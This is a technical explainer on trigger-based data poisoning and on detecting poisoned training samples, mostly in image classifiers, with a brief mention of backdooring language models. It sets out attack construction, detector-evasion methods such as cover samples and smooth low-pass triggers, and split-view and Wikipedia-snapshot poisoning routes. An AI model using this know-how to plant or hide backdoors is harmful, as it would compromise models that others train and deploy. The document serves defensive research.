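# Detecting trigger-based poisoning in training data before a model is deployed

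## Trigger-based poisoning and the detection pipeline

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. In trigger-based poisoning, the attacker alters or inserts a small share of the training samples so that each contains a trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a phrase, and is paired with an output the attacker chose. A model trained on this data behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the chosen output when the trigger appears. The learned link between the trigger and the output is called a backdoor.

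The attacker needs access only to some of the training data, not to the model, and large training sets offer many ways to get it. Carlini and co-workers, cited by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection, by buying expired domains that it still indexed. Even smaller shares may be enough for language models, since 250 documents planted a backdoor in one pretraining experiment. Since 2018, researchers have proposed detectors that search a training set for poisoned samples before the resulting model is deployed. Most of the evidence about these detectors comes from image classifiers, where the attack is also easiest to follow.

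### One patch in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify images with a certain trigger as airplanes, the target class. The attacker takes 500 training images from the other nine classes, stamps the trigger, a small white square, into one corner of each, and relabels them as airplanes.

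The dataset still holds 50,000 images, and 500 of them are poisoned, so the poisoning rate is 1%. The "airplane" class has grown to 5,500 images, 500 of which show objects from other classes, such as frogs and trucks, with a square in the corner. Target-class contamination is therefore 500/5,500, or 9.1%. Target-class contamination often matters more than the poisoning rate because many detectors compare a sample only with others that have the same label.

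Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error across all these images. When a patched frog is labelled "airplane", the frog's shape is poor evidence for that label, since nearly 5,000 other frogs in the set are labelled "frog". The white square is excellent evidence because every training image that has one is labelled "airplane". The model can fit all the images by classifying ordinary ones as usual and adding one rule, that the square means airplane. Once the model is in use, the attacker can make it classify any image as an airplane by adding the square.

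BadNets, a 2017 attack, used this construction. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, treat it as the founding work of the field. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested a close match to the example by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 square, which covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. Over five training runs, the model assigned 91.7% of triggered test images to the target class. The network was small and trained for only ten epochs (passes over the data), so the exact figure should not be given much weight. Larger networks learn the link between trigger and class from fewer examples. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, reached 100% by poisoning 0.3% of the data, or 150 images, using ResNet18,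 a common image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters.

The 9.1% figure depends on CIFAR-10's large, equal classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but splits them into 100 classes of 500, so the same 500 relabelled images would make up half of the target class. Unlike CIFAR-10, real datasets are often imbalanced, and *RPP* (2026) reports that class imbalance raises the attack's success and sharply lowers the accuracy of existing detectors.

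### What each side has

Qi and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who can manipulate up to half of the training set and knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the defences that might be in use. An attack designed with knowledge of the defences is called an adaptive attack. The attacker has no control over training itself. Editing the finished model's weights is a different problem, because it need not leave any trace in the data.

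The defender has the whole dataset and can train any number of models on it, in any way. Qi and colleagues call this the defender's home-field advantage, because the attacker cannot interfere after handing over the data. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate, and cannot be sure that the data is poisoned at all. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumptions and also treats the type of attack as unknown.

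Many detectors rely on a verified clean set, a small collection of samples that the defender trusts to be free of poison. Qi and colleagues assume between 250 and 2,000 such images for CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues use 30 per class. Even at these sizes, the assumption is demanding. Han and colleagues cite a study by Zeng and co-workers in which five defences of this kind broke down when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. In the same study, 48 professional annotators inspected samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the image but not its label. A defender who builds the trusted set by eye may well let poison into it.

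Detection also depends on how much of the training the defender controls. A team with a small budget may train only a small classifier on top of a pre-trained encoder (a model, or part of one, that turns a sample into a vector of numbers). *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested detectors under a similar restriction, with 20% of the target class poisoned. None reached a sufficient detection rate or produced a classifier free of the backdoor, even though the poisoned share was twice that in the CIFAR-10 example.

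### Labels and triggers

The example is a dirty-label attack, meaning that its poisoned samples carry a wrong label. Anyone who saw a patched frog labelled "airplane" would notice the error, but nobody is likely to look through 50,000 images, and ordinary datasets also contain accidental labelling mistakes.

A clean-label attack removes that clue. The attacker stamps the trigger on 500 of the 5,000 genuine airplanes and changes no labels. The poisoning rate is again 1%, but the class does not grow, so contamination is 10%. In CIFAR-10, this attack can reach a poisoning rate of at most 10%, by poisoning every airplane.

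Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant because the image's natural features already predict its label. If a patched airplane is labelled "airplane", the model can rely on the wings and fuselage, so the patch contributes little to training. One way around this is to add small adversarial perturbations that suppress the natural features, which makes the trigger the best remaining predictor of the label. Another method, SIG, lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, SIG needed a poisoning rate of 2% to reach a success rate of 80.2%, while a plain patch reached 100% at a rate of 0.3%. On traffic signs, SIG reached only 52.9%. Yang and colleagues dropped three of their four clean-label attacks from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection, because none of the configurations they tried had a success rate above 80%.

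A fixed trigger, like the white square, is the same on every image, while a sample-specific trigger changes with the image. Some sample-specific attacks train a generator to draw a new pattern for each input, and others use steganography to hide a message in the pixels. WaNet, often grouped with these, warps the image slightly. These attacks leave no single patch for a detector to find, and people often can't see the change. However, the attacker has to poison more of the training data. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that WaNet stopped working below a poisoning rate of 2%, and one of the steganographic attacks below 1%.

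Some attackers also add cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the running example, a few hundred more patched frogs would keep the label "frog". Because the square no longer guarantees the label "airplane", the model has to learn a more complicated rule, and its internal representations of poisoned images differ less from those of clean images. TaCT and Adap-Blend, two attacks designed to defeat detectors that rely on these differences, both use cover samples. Benchmarks usually report the cover rate separately from the poisoning rate.

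### Measuring the attack and the detector

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the trained model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from classes other than the target that the model assigns to the target class. Inputs from the target class are excluded because classifying a triggered airplane as an airplane is no evidence of a backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues define ASR over the whole test set, and by that definition a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Even with the target class excluded, a model with no backdoor can score above zero because it sometimes mistakes other inputs for the target class. Tamang measured an ASR of 3.9% on models trained without poison.

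Clean accuracy gives almost no information about ASR because the two are measured on different inputs. An ordinary test set contains no white squares, so testing never activates the extra rule. In Qi and colleagues' patch experiment, accuracy was 94.1% without poison and 93.8% with it, even though the poisoned model's ASR was 100%. Tamang saw a drop from 77.9% to 76.8%, about as large as the variation between runs. On handwritten digits, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that backdoor poisoning never changed accuracy by more than about 1.2 percentage points, whereas flipping labels without a trigger visibly damaged the model.

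The damage is sometimes larger. In Qi and colleagues' runs, WaNet lowered average accuracy on traffic signs by about four points. But to notice such a loss, a defender would have to know how accurate the model would have been if trained on unpoisoned data, which the defender does not have. If the test images came from the same contaminated source as the training images, classifying a patched frog as an airplane would even count as correct.

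A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. When poison is rare, a detector can have a high TPR and a low FPR but still have low precision. On a patch attack with the example's 1% poisoning rate, Yang and colleagues' own detector had a TPR of 98.2% and an FPR of 1.02%. It flagged 491 of the 500 poisoned images and about 505 of the 49,500 clean ones, so its precision was about 491/996, or 49%.

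### The detector as two functions

Qi and colleagues describe every detector as two functions applied in turn. The characteristic function $\phi$ takes a sample $x$ and its label $y$ and returns features, meaning any measured properties that might tell poisoned samples from clean ones. The decision function $\xi$ takes those features, together with the label, and returns 1 for "flag" or 0 for "keep":

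$$\xi[\phi(x, y; \theta), y] \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the model that produces the features, if there is one. The label appears again in $\xi$ because the decision often depends on the class, as when a detector checks whether an image labeled "airplane" is unusual for that class. One common choice of $\phi$ is the vector of activations just before the network's last layer, with a clustering rule as $\xi$. A detector that checks the image's frequency spectrum for artefacts also fits the scheme and does not need a model trained on the suspect data.

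Flagging everything would give a TPR of 100% and leave nothing to train on, so the defender needs a constraint. Write $\tilde{D}$ for the poisoned dataset, $\mathcal{A}$ for the ordinary training procedure and $\epsilon$ for the largest tolerable FPR. The defender's problem is

$$\max_{\xi} \; \mathrm{TPR}(\phi, \tilde{\theta}, \xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FPR}(\phi, \tilde{\theta}, \xi) \le \epsilon, \qquad \tilde{\theta} = \mathcal{A}(\tilde{D}).$$

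With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the defender in the example accepts the loss of up to 495 clean images. This version of the problem describes post-hoc detection, in which the defender trains a model normally, lets the attack succeed, and then looks for its traces. In proactive detection, the defender also chooses the training procedure to make poisoned samples stand out. This choice cannot lower the best achievable TPR, because ordinary training remains an option, but a badly designed procedure can still do worse than ordinary training. Qi and colleagues propose a proactive procedure called confusion training.

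A defender cannot solve either problem as written, because computing TPR requires knowing which samples are poisoned. A defender can estimate FPR from a verified clean set, but has no comparable way to estimate TPR when the trigger is unknown. Practical detectors therefore rely on an assumption about how poisoned samples behave, such as that they form a small separate cluster within their class, and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

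### The example, stage by stage

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the task as splitting a training set into a cleaned set and a suspicious set. For the patched CIFAR-10, the defender starts with the 50,000 raw images and can screen them for wrong labels, duplicates or odd pixel patterns before training anything. Next, the defender trains a ResNet18 on the whole set, including the poisoned images, and passes each image through it to obtain a feature vector, typically the 512 numbers that feed the last layer. The defender then scores each image by how far its vector lies from the others in its labelled class, hoping that the 500 patched images in the airplane class will stand out together. The defender flags images whose scores pass a threshold, or flags a fixed quota of the highest scores. At the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured,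 this flags 996 images, and removing them leaves 49,004, nine of them still poisoned. The defender trains a new model from scratch on the remaining images and checks its clean accuracy. A researcher who planted the patch can also stamp it on test images from the other nine classes and count how many the new model classifies as airplanes. That count would settle whether the cleaning worked, but a real defender can't measure it without the patch.

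### The 2023 benchmark and its successors

Much of the comparative evidence on these detectors comes from experiments by Qi and colleagues, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023. They tested their own detector on four datasets, including ImageNet (1.3 million photographs) and Ember (a malware-classification set), but compared it with seven other detectors on only two, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. GTSRB is a German collection of traffic signs with 43 classes and 39,211 training images, which they resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of those on GTSRB, training a ResNet18 for each and repeating every setting three times. They set aside 2,000 test images as the verified clean set. They considered a detector successful against an attack if its true positive rate exceeded 80%.

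They kept poisoning rates low, looking for the smallest rate at which each attack still worked. On CIFAR-10, eight of the eleven attacks ran at 0.3%, two at 2% and WaNet at 5%. For a patch attack, 0.3% means 150 images, or about 3% of the target class, so the running example, at 9.1%, is an easier case than most of this benchmark. On GTSRB, the patch attack ran at 1%, or about 392 images. These would make up some 30% of a target class of average size, a much larger share than the same 1% rate would produce on CIFAR-10.

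Some of the competing detectors used information that no real defender would have. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which rank samples by how unusual their features are, removed a quota calculated from the true poisoning rate. Spectral signatures removed one and a half times the total number of poisoned images from every class. With 150 poisoned images, that is 225 from each of ten classes, or 2,250 in all, of which at least 2,100 must be clean. Removing 2,100 clean images gives the 4.2% FPR that the benchmark reports for the patch attack, so a better ranking could not have lowered it.

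The benchmark is now dated, and *BackdoorBench* (2024) is broader, with four datasets, four model architectures, five poisoning rates and 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, though many of those defences do not search the training data. In *SoK* (2025), Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, few had been tested against clean-label attacks, and almost none against an adaptive attack. When they tested selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

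The newest direct comparison of poisoned-sample detectors, by Yang and colleagues (November 2026), covers nine detectors and twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with ten runs per setting. Each of the eight existing detectors fell below a TPR of 80% on at least one attack in every dataset, while their own new detector never fell below 98%. Qi and colleagues' detector had also performed best in their own benchmark, so the new result calls for some caution until outside researchers repeat the test.

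Results from one comparison do not reliably hold in the other. Confusion training caught more than 90% of the poisoned images in every CIFAR-10 and GTSRB setting of the 2023 benchmark, but none in six of Yang and colleagues' thirty settings. Yang and colleagues gave it 30 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10 that is 300 images, compared with 2,000 in the benchmark, which may explain part of the gap. On CIFAR-100 it is 3,000, yet the method still missed every poisoned image in three settings. The poisoning rates also differ. A patch attack at 5% on CIFAR-100 adds about 2,500 poisoned images to a class of 500 clean ones, so a detector that assumes poisoned images are the minority looks for the wrong group.

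## Screening raw data before training a model

A defender can run some checks before training anything on the suspect data. These checks compare files with records of their origin, or examine images and labels directly, sometimes with a model trained elsewhere. Each check detects only some attacks.

### Source records

A source record gives a sample's web address or contributor, its date of collection and, ideally, a fingerprint of the file. Such records matter most for web-scale image sets, because many maintainers publish only an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can exploit this delay by buying a domain in the index after it expires and serving different images from the old addresses. They called this split-view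 poisoning because the maintainer saw one image and the user receives another.

Buying the 0.01% share mentioned earlier would have cost at most $60 a year at 2023 prices, in LAION-400M or any other dataset the researchers studied. Older datasets were more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

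This attacker cannot edit the captions, but can pick addresses whose captions already mention airplanes and use those addresses to serve images of frogs with the trigger patch. This amounts to a dirty-label attack without changing any labels.

Domain ownership records can help expose images that were swapped after a dataset's release. Carlini and colleagues looked for images that had changed since release on domains that had also changed owner. They compared images by visual similarity in CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, and found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. A domain reseller had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. They found no sign that anyone had used this method to poison CC3M or LAION-400M. The check would miss a site whose owner was malicious from the start, because it depends on a change of ownership.

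### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel produces an unrelated number, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same number. When listing each image $x_i$, the maintainer computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ and stores it in the index. The downloader computes $H(x'_i)$ for the file it receives and discards the file if the result differs from $h_i$. A match is overwhelming evidence that the file is bit-for-bit identical to the one the maintainer hashed.

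A matching hash is not evidence that the original file was clean. Suppose an attacker posts 500 images of frogs, each with a trigger patch and a caption calling it an airplane, before the maintainer's crawler arrives. The maintainer hashes the patched images, and every later download matches. The same problem arises when a maintainer adds hashes to an old index without having kept the original files, because the hashes are then computed from whatever the servers returned that day. For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues had numerical summaries of the original images but not the files, so they could not run an exact comparison.

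An image hash doesn't cover the caption, and anyone who can replace the index can replace the hashes in it. Publishers can address both problems by digitally signing each version of the index with a private key, so that users can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who issued the version and that nobody has altered it since, but a publisher can unknowingly sign poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues assume that maintainers are honest and that the index is free of poison.

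In practice, hashes often failed because they didn't cover the images or because download scripts didn't check them. LAION-5B came with hashes of the image addresses and captions, so a swapped image would have passed. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older collections of faces, did have image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

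A strict check that each image still matches its original file can discard much of a dataset. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the files downloaded in 2018. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. Websites often resize and re-encode images, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, even though every swapped image produces one. A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same under small visual changes, would keep more of the data. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match a given perceptual hash, and a nine-pixel patch may hardly change the hash anyway.

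### Poison inside the official copy

Hashes cannot detect poison that is already in the official copy. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles twice a month, and at the time of the study it copied the articles in order by ID number. An attacker could predict when an article would be copied and edit it just beforehand. A moderator might revert the edit minutes later, but the snapshot would keep it, and everyone who downloaded that snapshot would receive a poisoned file with a valid hash.

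Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most Wikipedia articles would be copied. They estimated, without editing any articles themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia by timing edits with these predictions. Rate limits and account bans would lower that figure in practice.

Two proposed remedies change when Wikipedia takes or releases its snapshots. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a briefly visible edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending this waiting period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both remedies rely on moderators recognising the edit as malicious, which they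 might not do if the trigger phrase reads like ordinary text.

### Duplicates and labels

A near-duplicate search computes a perceptual hash or a feature vector for every image and looks for pairs that nearly match. It can catch an attacker who adds altered copies to a set that still contains the originals. For example, it would match a patched frog labelled "airplane" with the original labelled "frog", and the conflicting labels would reveal the tampering. The running CIFAR-10 example has no such pair because the attacker overwrote the originals. The white square that the poisoned images share doesn't help the search either, because a patch that small does little to make a frog resemble a truck.

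A label-consistency check compares an image's label with what the image appears to show. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger–Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, an earlier method called Deep k-NN, which removes poisoned images by nearest-neighbour voting in a feature space. Suppose an image of a frog has a trigger patch and the label "airplane". With an encoder trained on other data, most of its 50 nearest neighbours would probably be ordinary frogs, so the majority label would be "frog".

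The vote doesn't depend on recognising the trigger. A frog labelled "airplane" is mislabelled whether the trigger is a patch or a warp, so this check can in principle catch sample-specific triggers that are hard to see. But it can't detect clean-label attacks, where the patched image really is an airplane, or cover samples, whose labels are also correct. A trigger that covers the whole image could also defeat it if the encoder grouped the triggered images together, because each one's neighbours would also be labelled "airplane". Accidental labelling mistakes will produce false alarms, especially among web captions.

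The encoder has to be trustworthy too. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that hide a backdoor in a published pre-trained encoder, which passes it on to models built on top. Poisoned web data can also compromise an encoder. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a CLIP-type model, which matches images with text. In 60% of cases, the model then misclassified the chosen image in the way the attacker wanted. That experiment used no trigger, but it matters here because models of this type are an obvious choice for checking labels.

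### Frequency-domain scanning

A frequency scan ignores the label and looks for traces that the trigger leaves in the image. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built a detector of this kind around the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is also the basis of JPEG compression. The DCT rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves. For one colour channel with $N \times N$ pixel values $g(x,y)$, the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency $k_x$ and vertical frequency $k_y$ is

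$$D(k_x,k_y) = w(k_x)\,w(k_y)\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} g(x,y)\,\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\left(x+\tfrac12\right)k_x\right]\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\left(y+\tfrac12\right)k_y\right]$$

where the factors $w$ only set the scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixel values per channel and gets 1,024 coefficients. Those with small $k_x$ and $k_y$ describe gradual changes across the picture, and those with large values describe rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels.

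Colours in a photograph mostly change gradually, so low frequencies dominate. On average, the spectrum of natural images falls off roughly with the square of the frequency. The frequency transform is linear, so stamping a white square on a photo of a frog adds the spectrum of the pixel changes to the spectrum of the photo. A small square with hard edges contains nearly every frequency, including high ones at which the photo has little energy.

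Zeng and colleagues found high-frequency traces from all eight triggers they examined, though the causes differed. Blending a faint second image into a photograph makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Image generators leave traces when they enlarge a small internal representation to full size.

The detector is a classifier trained on the DCT coefficients of clean images and of copies damaged with synthetic triggers. Each damaged copy has an added white rectangle, coloured rectangle, random noise, shadow or faint second image. For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a six-layer convolutional network trained on 100,000 images, half of them damaged. It labels each image "clean" or "manipulated" but does not identify the trigger or the target class.

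The detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average across the tested triggers and datasets, although it had seen none of these triggers in training. Its lowest detection rate was 90.5%, for the BadNets square on CIFAR-10. An otherwise similar classifier that used pixels instead of DCT coefficients caught only 1.4% of those images. Network size also mattered, as a linear classifier on the DCT coefficients caught 28.4%. A linear classifier was enough for larger face photographs, which have many more high-frequency coefficients.

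Qi and colleagues ran the pre-trained classifier that Zeng and colleagues supplied, unchanged, in the 2023 benchmark. The table gives its true and false positive rates on nine of the eleven attacks. On the other two, Trojan and TaCT, the classifier caught every poisoned image.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10: TPR / FPR | GTSRB: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 100% / 0.8% | 100% / 34.3% |
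| CL | patch, correct label | 100% / 0.8% | not run |
| Dynamic | generated for each image | 99.3% / 0.8% | 84.8% / 34.3% |
| Blend | faint second image | 90.7% / 0.8% | 93.6% / 34.3% |
| ISSBA | hidden message | 80.3% / 0.8% | not run |
| Adap-Blend | faint second image, with cover samples | 78.0% / 1.0% | 79.7% / 34.4% |
| Adap-Patch | faint patches, with cover samples | 65.3% / 1.2% | 69.2% / 34.6% |
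| SIG | faint wave, correct label | 41.0% / 0.7% | 63.5% / 34.1% |
| WaNet | slight warp | 6.1% / 10.8% | 33.9% / 40.7% |

The scan's results depend far more on the trigger's texture than on the labels. The scan easily detects CL, a clean-label attack that a label check would miss, because CL uses a patch. SIG's smooth wave and WaNet's warp add few sharp edges, and the scan misses most of the CIFAR-10 images that contain them.

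On WaNet, the filter flags clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, it would remove about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images and about 5,100 of the 47,500 others, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to about 5.2%. Most of the extra false positives are probably cover samples, which WaNet's original design warps with a randomly disturbed, rougher version of the trigger. Cover samples made up 10% of the data in this experiment, which is close to the rise in the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 and would also account for the smaller rise on GTSRB.

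An attacker who knows about the scan can also design a smooth trigger. Zeng and colleagues made one by repeatedly computing a perturbation that pushes images towards one class and applying a low-pass filter to it. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the trigger worked on 97.25% of test images. On GTSRB, a trigger made the same way reduced the detection rate to 55.3%. Training the detector further on that trigger raised the rate to 85.5%, but a defender can do this only after anticipating the attack. Training on a single simpler low-pass trigger did not generalise to others.

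### The same filter on another dataset

When the data contained no poison, the same filter flagged 0.8% of CIFAR-10 (about 400 photographs) and 34.4% of GTSRB (about 13,500 traffic signs). The higher rate on GTSRB is likely because traffic signs have printed borders and hard-edged symbols, which resemble the rectangles the classifier learned to associate with tampering.

Zeng and colleagues had seen a larger shift in their own tests. When they applied a detector trained on CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, it still caught 99.6% of BadNets images, but its overall accuracy was 68.2%. Half of the test images were clean, so these figures imply a false positive rate of about 63%. A detector trained on GTSRB itself did much better, though its implied false positive rate was still 12%.

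Further training the CIFAR-10 detector on 100 clean GTSRB images and damaged copies of them lowered its implied FPR to about 17% for most triggers, but its detection of the Blend trigger fell from 96.2% to 45.7%. Adjusting the detector to one dataset's normal images can therefore make it worse at detecting a particular trigger.

A fixed filter's error rates do not carry over from one dataset to the next. A high true positive rate on the new data is not reassuring if the false positive rate has risen too. The defender can detect a bad mismatch with little effort by first running the filter on a verified clean set from the new source. At a false positive rate of 34%, even 100 clean images would produce about 34 flags.

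Discarding a third of the data may lower accuracy less than expected. In Qi and colleagues' test on unpoisoned GTSRB, filtering reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 95.7%. But GTSRB is an easy dataset with many similar images, and accuracy might fall more on a smaller or more varied set.

### Screening while the dataset is being built

Stein and colleagues propose DBOM, a screen for the data collection stage that tries to identify both the trigger and the object in each image. It uses CLIP with its encoders frozen, so the suspect data does not change them. DBOM learns a collection of visual prompts, which are vectors that represent recurring visual features. For each new image, it retrieves the two closest prompts, intended to represent the trigger and the object. A penalty during training keeps the two from becoming too similar. DBOM then compares the image with text descriptions of possible trigger–object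 pairs and chooses the best match.

Learning the two parts separately helps when an attacker reuses a trigger. If the training examples show a square patch only on stop signs, DBOM can still recognise the patch on a yield sign. Stein and colleagues tested DBOM on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and report that it detects both familiar and new pairings of trigger and object.

Although DBOM can handle new pairings of triggers and objects, it was not built to recognise new triggers, because it chooses from a list of triggers for which it has seen examples. The frequency detector learns from random damage and needs no such list. If an attacker uses a new trigger, DBOM's prediction of the object may still be useful, because a curator could compare it with the supplied label. For example, if DBOM predicted "frog" for a patched frog labelled "airplane", the mismatch would be grounds for suspicion even if DBOM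 got the trigger wrong.

### Keeping a log of discards

Stein and colleagues object to the usual practice of deleting flagged images because it destroys information about which objects the attacker targeted. Deletion can also fail to remove the backdoor. In the benchmark's Adap-Patch attack on CIFAR-10, the frequency filter flags about 98 of the 150 poisoned images, along with about 600 clean ones. The remaining 52 or so poisoned images are enough to plant the backdoor, and Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 98.5% after retraining on the filtered data.

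Those 52 images are now also harder to find, since the poisoning rate has dropped to about 0.1%. Qi and colleagues show that, for the Blend attack, poisoned images separate less clearly from clean ones in a model's features at 0.1% than at 1%. If the team has deleted the flagged images, it no longer has its best examples of the trigger.

A team should therefore quarantine flagged files and log each one with its hash, source, label and score, and the name and version of the check that flagged it. If the filter is miscalibrated, as on the traffic signs, the team can restore the clean images. If several flagged files came from one recently sold domain, the team can inspect everything else from that domain more closely, including files that passed every check.

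## Turning samples into features

An encoder turns each sample into a list of numbers, and a detector can use only the differences between samples that those numbers preserve. In the running example, useful features must distinguish a genuine airplane, which the poisoned model classifies as "airplane" because of its content, from a patched frog, which it classifies as "airplane" because of the white square.

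An attacker might put a square on an image of a frog and label it "airplane". Some encoders represent the frog as a frog, which exposes the wrong label. Others represent the square, or its effect on the model, so that patched images stand out among the airplanes. The difference matters most for clean-label attacks, where the square is on a real airplane. The label is then correct, so features that describe only the airplane give no sign of poison.

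### Activations of a model trained on the suspect data

The most common features come from a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the whole suspect dataset. For each image $x$, the network computes a vector $h(x)$ in its last hidden layer. The final layer then gives each class $c$ a score:

$$s_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

Training raises the "airplane" score for both real airplanes and patched frogs. The model may be almost 100% confident in both cases, so the final scores can hide large differences between their vectors. An airplane's vector may have large values in coordinates that respond to wings, while a patched frog's may have large values in coordinates that respond to the square.

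The first stage of a ResNet18 produces 65,536 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, mostly about local edges and colours, and a small square trigger changes few of them. The last hidden layer condenses the image to 512 numbers that are useful for predicting labels. Most detectors use this layer because the trigger predicts a label very well, so training tends to preserve it there.

The next step is to group the vectors by label. Across the whole dataset, the largest differences are between classes, such as airplanes and trucks. Within the "airplane" class, those differences disappear, so the contrast between patched and unpatched images is more likely to stand out.

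Many detectors then reduce the 512 numbers to a few by projecting the vectors onto the directions in which the class varies most. This removes noise but can also discard the trigger. Let $\epsilon$ be the target-class contamination and $\Delta$ the difference between the average poisoned vector and the average clean one. Along the direction of $\Delta$, the gap between the two groups adds a variance of

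$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

At the example's 9.1% contamination, the factor in front is 0.083. If the attacker poisons 0.1% of the dataset instead of 1%, 50 patched images make up about 1% of the class, and the factor falls to 0.0098. The same gap then adds less than an eighth as much variance. Ordinary differences, such as sky or runway in the background, may easily add more variance than that.

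This helps explain the weaker separation at 0.1% that Qi and colleagues observed for the Blend attack. They also found that separation varies between datasets. Changing the network can weaken it too. ResNet18 has 11.2 million parameters, but ResNet20 has only about 270,000, and its last hidden layer outputs only 64 numbers. A defender who changes the dataset or the network has to check the features again.

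The last hidden layer does not always separate poisoned from clean images best. FLARE, a detector proposed in 2024, collects abnormal activations from all hidden layers and combines them into one vector per image. Its designers found that the separation varies across layers. They were especially concerned with attacks that have no single target class, such as one that shifts every class's label to the next. Such a rule may be harder to learn than "square means airplane", so its effect may be weaker in the last layer. Combining many layers also adds many irrelevant numbers, so FLARE searches for a smaller set of dimensions in which the dataset splits into two groups.

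### Encoders that never use the suspect labels

As in the label-consistency check, an encoder trained without the attacker's labels should place an image of a patched frog near images of other frogs, which makes its label look wrong.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, get such features from the suspect images themselves. Their method, LABOR, first trains a MoCo encoder on the images without labels and sorts them into as many clusters as there are classes. A person then looks at up to 20 images from each cluster and names the cluster after the majority class. If 80% of a cluster belongs to one class, a majority vote over 15 images gives the right name 99.6% of the time. The defender also trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, and LABOR flags every image whose predicted class differs from its cluster's name. For example, it flags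 a patched frog that is in the "frog" cluster but that the classifier predicts is an "airplane".

On CIFAR-10 with a patch at a 1% poisoning rate, LABOR removed 5,253 images. Retraining on the rest lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 11.7% and clean accuracy from 93.0% to 92.7%. Only 500 images were poisoned, so at least 4,753 of the removed images were clean, a false positive rate of at least 9.6%. The likely cause is imperfect clustering, since only 82.5% of the images were in the right cluster.

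Other results from the same experiments are harder to explain. In a test with 5,000 images poisoned by WaNet, the warping attack, LABOR removed 5,327 images, hardly more than in the patch test. If it caught nearly all the poison, its false positives must have fallen from over 4,700 to a few hundred. If they stayed at that earlier level, thousands of poisoned images remained, yet the attack success rate fell to 10.1%. The method needs an independent test before a defender relies on these figures.

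Like other label checks, LABOR doesn't work against clean-label attacks, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. In these attacks, a patched airplane is still labeled "airplane", which matches both its cluster and its predicted class, and a better encoder would not change that.

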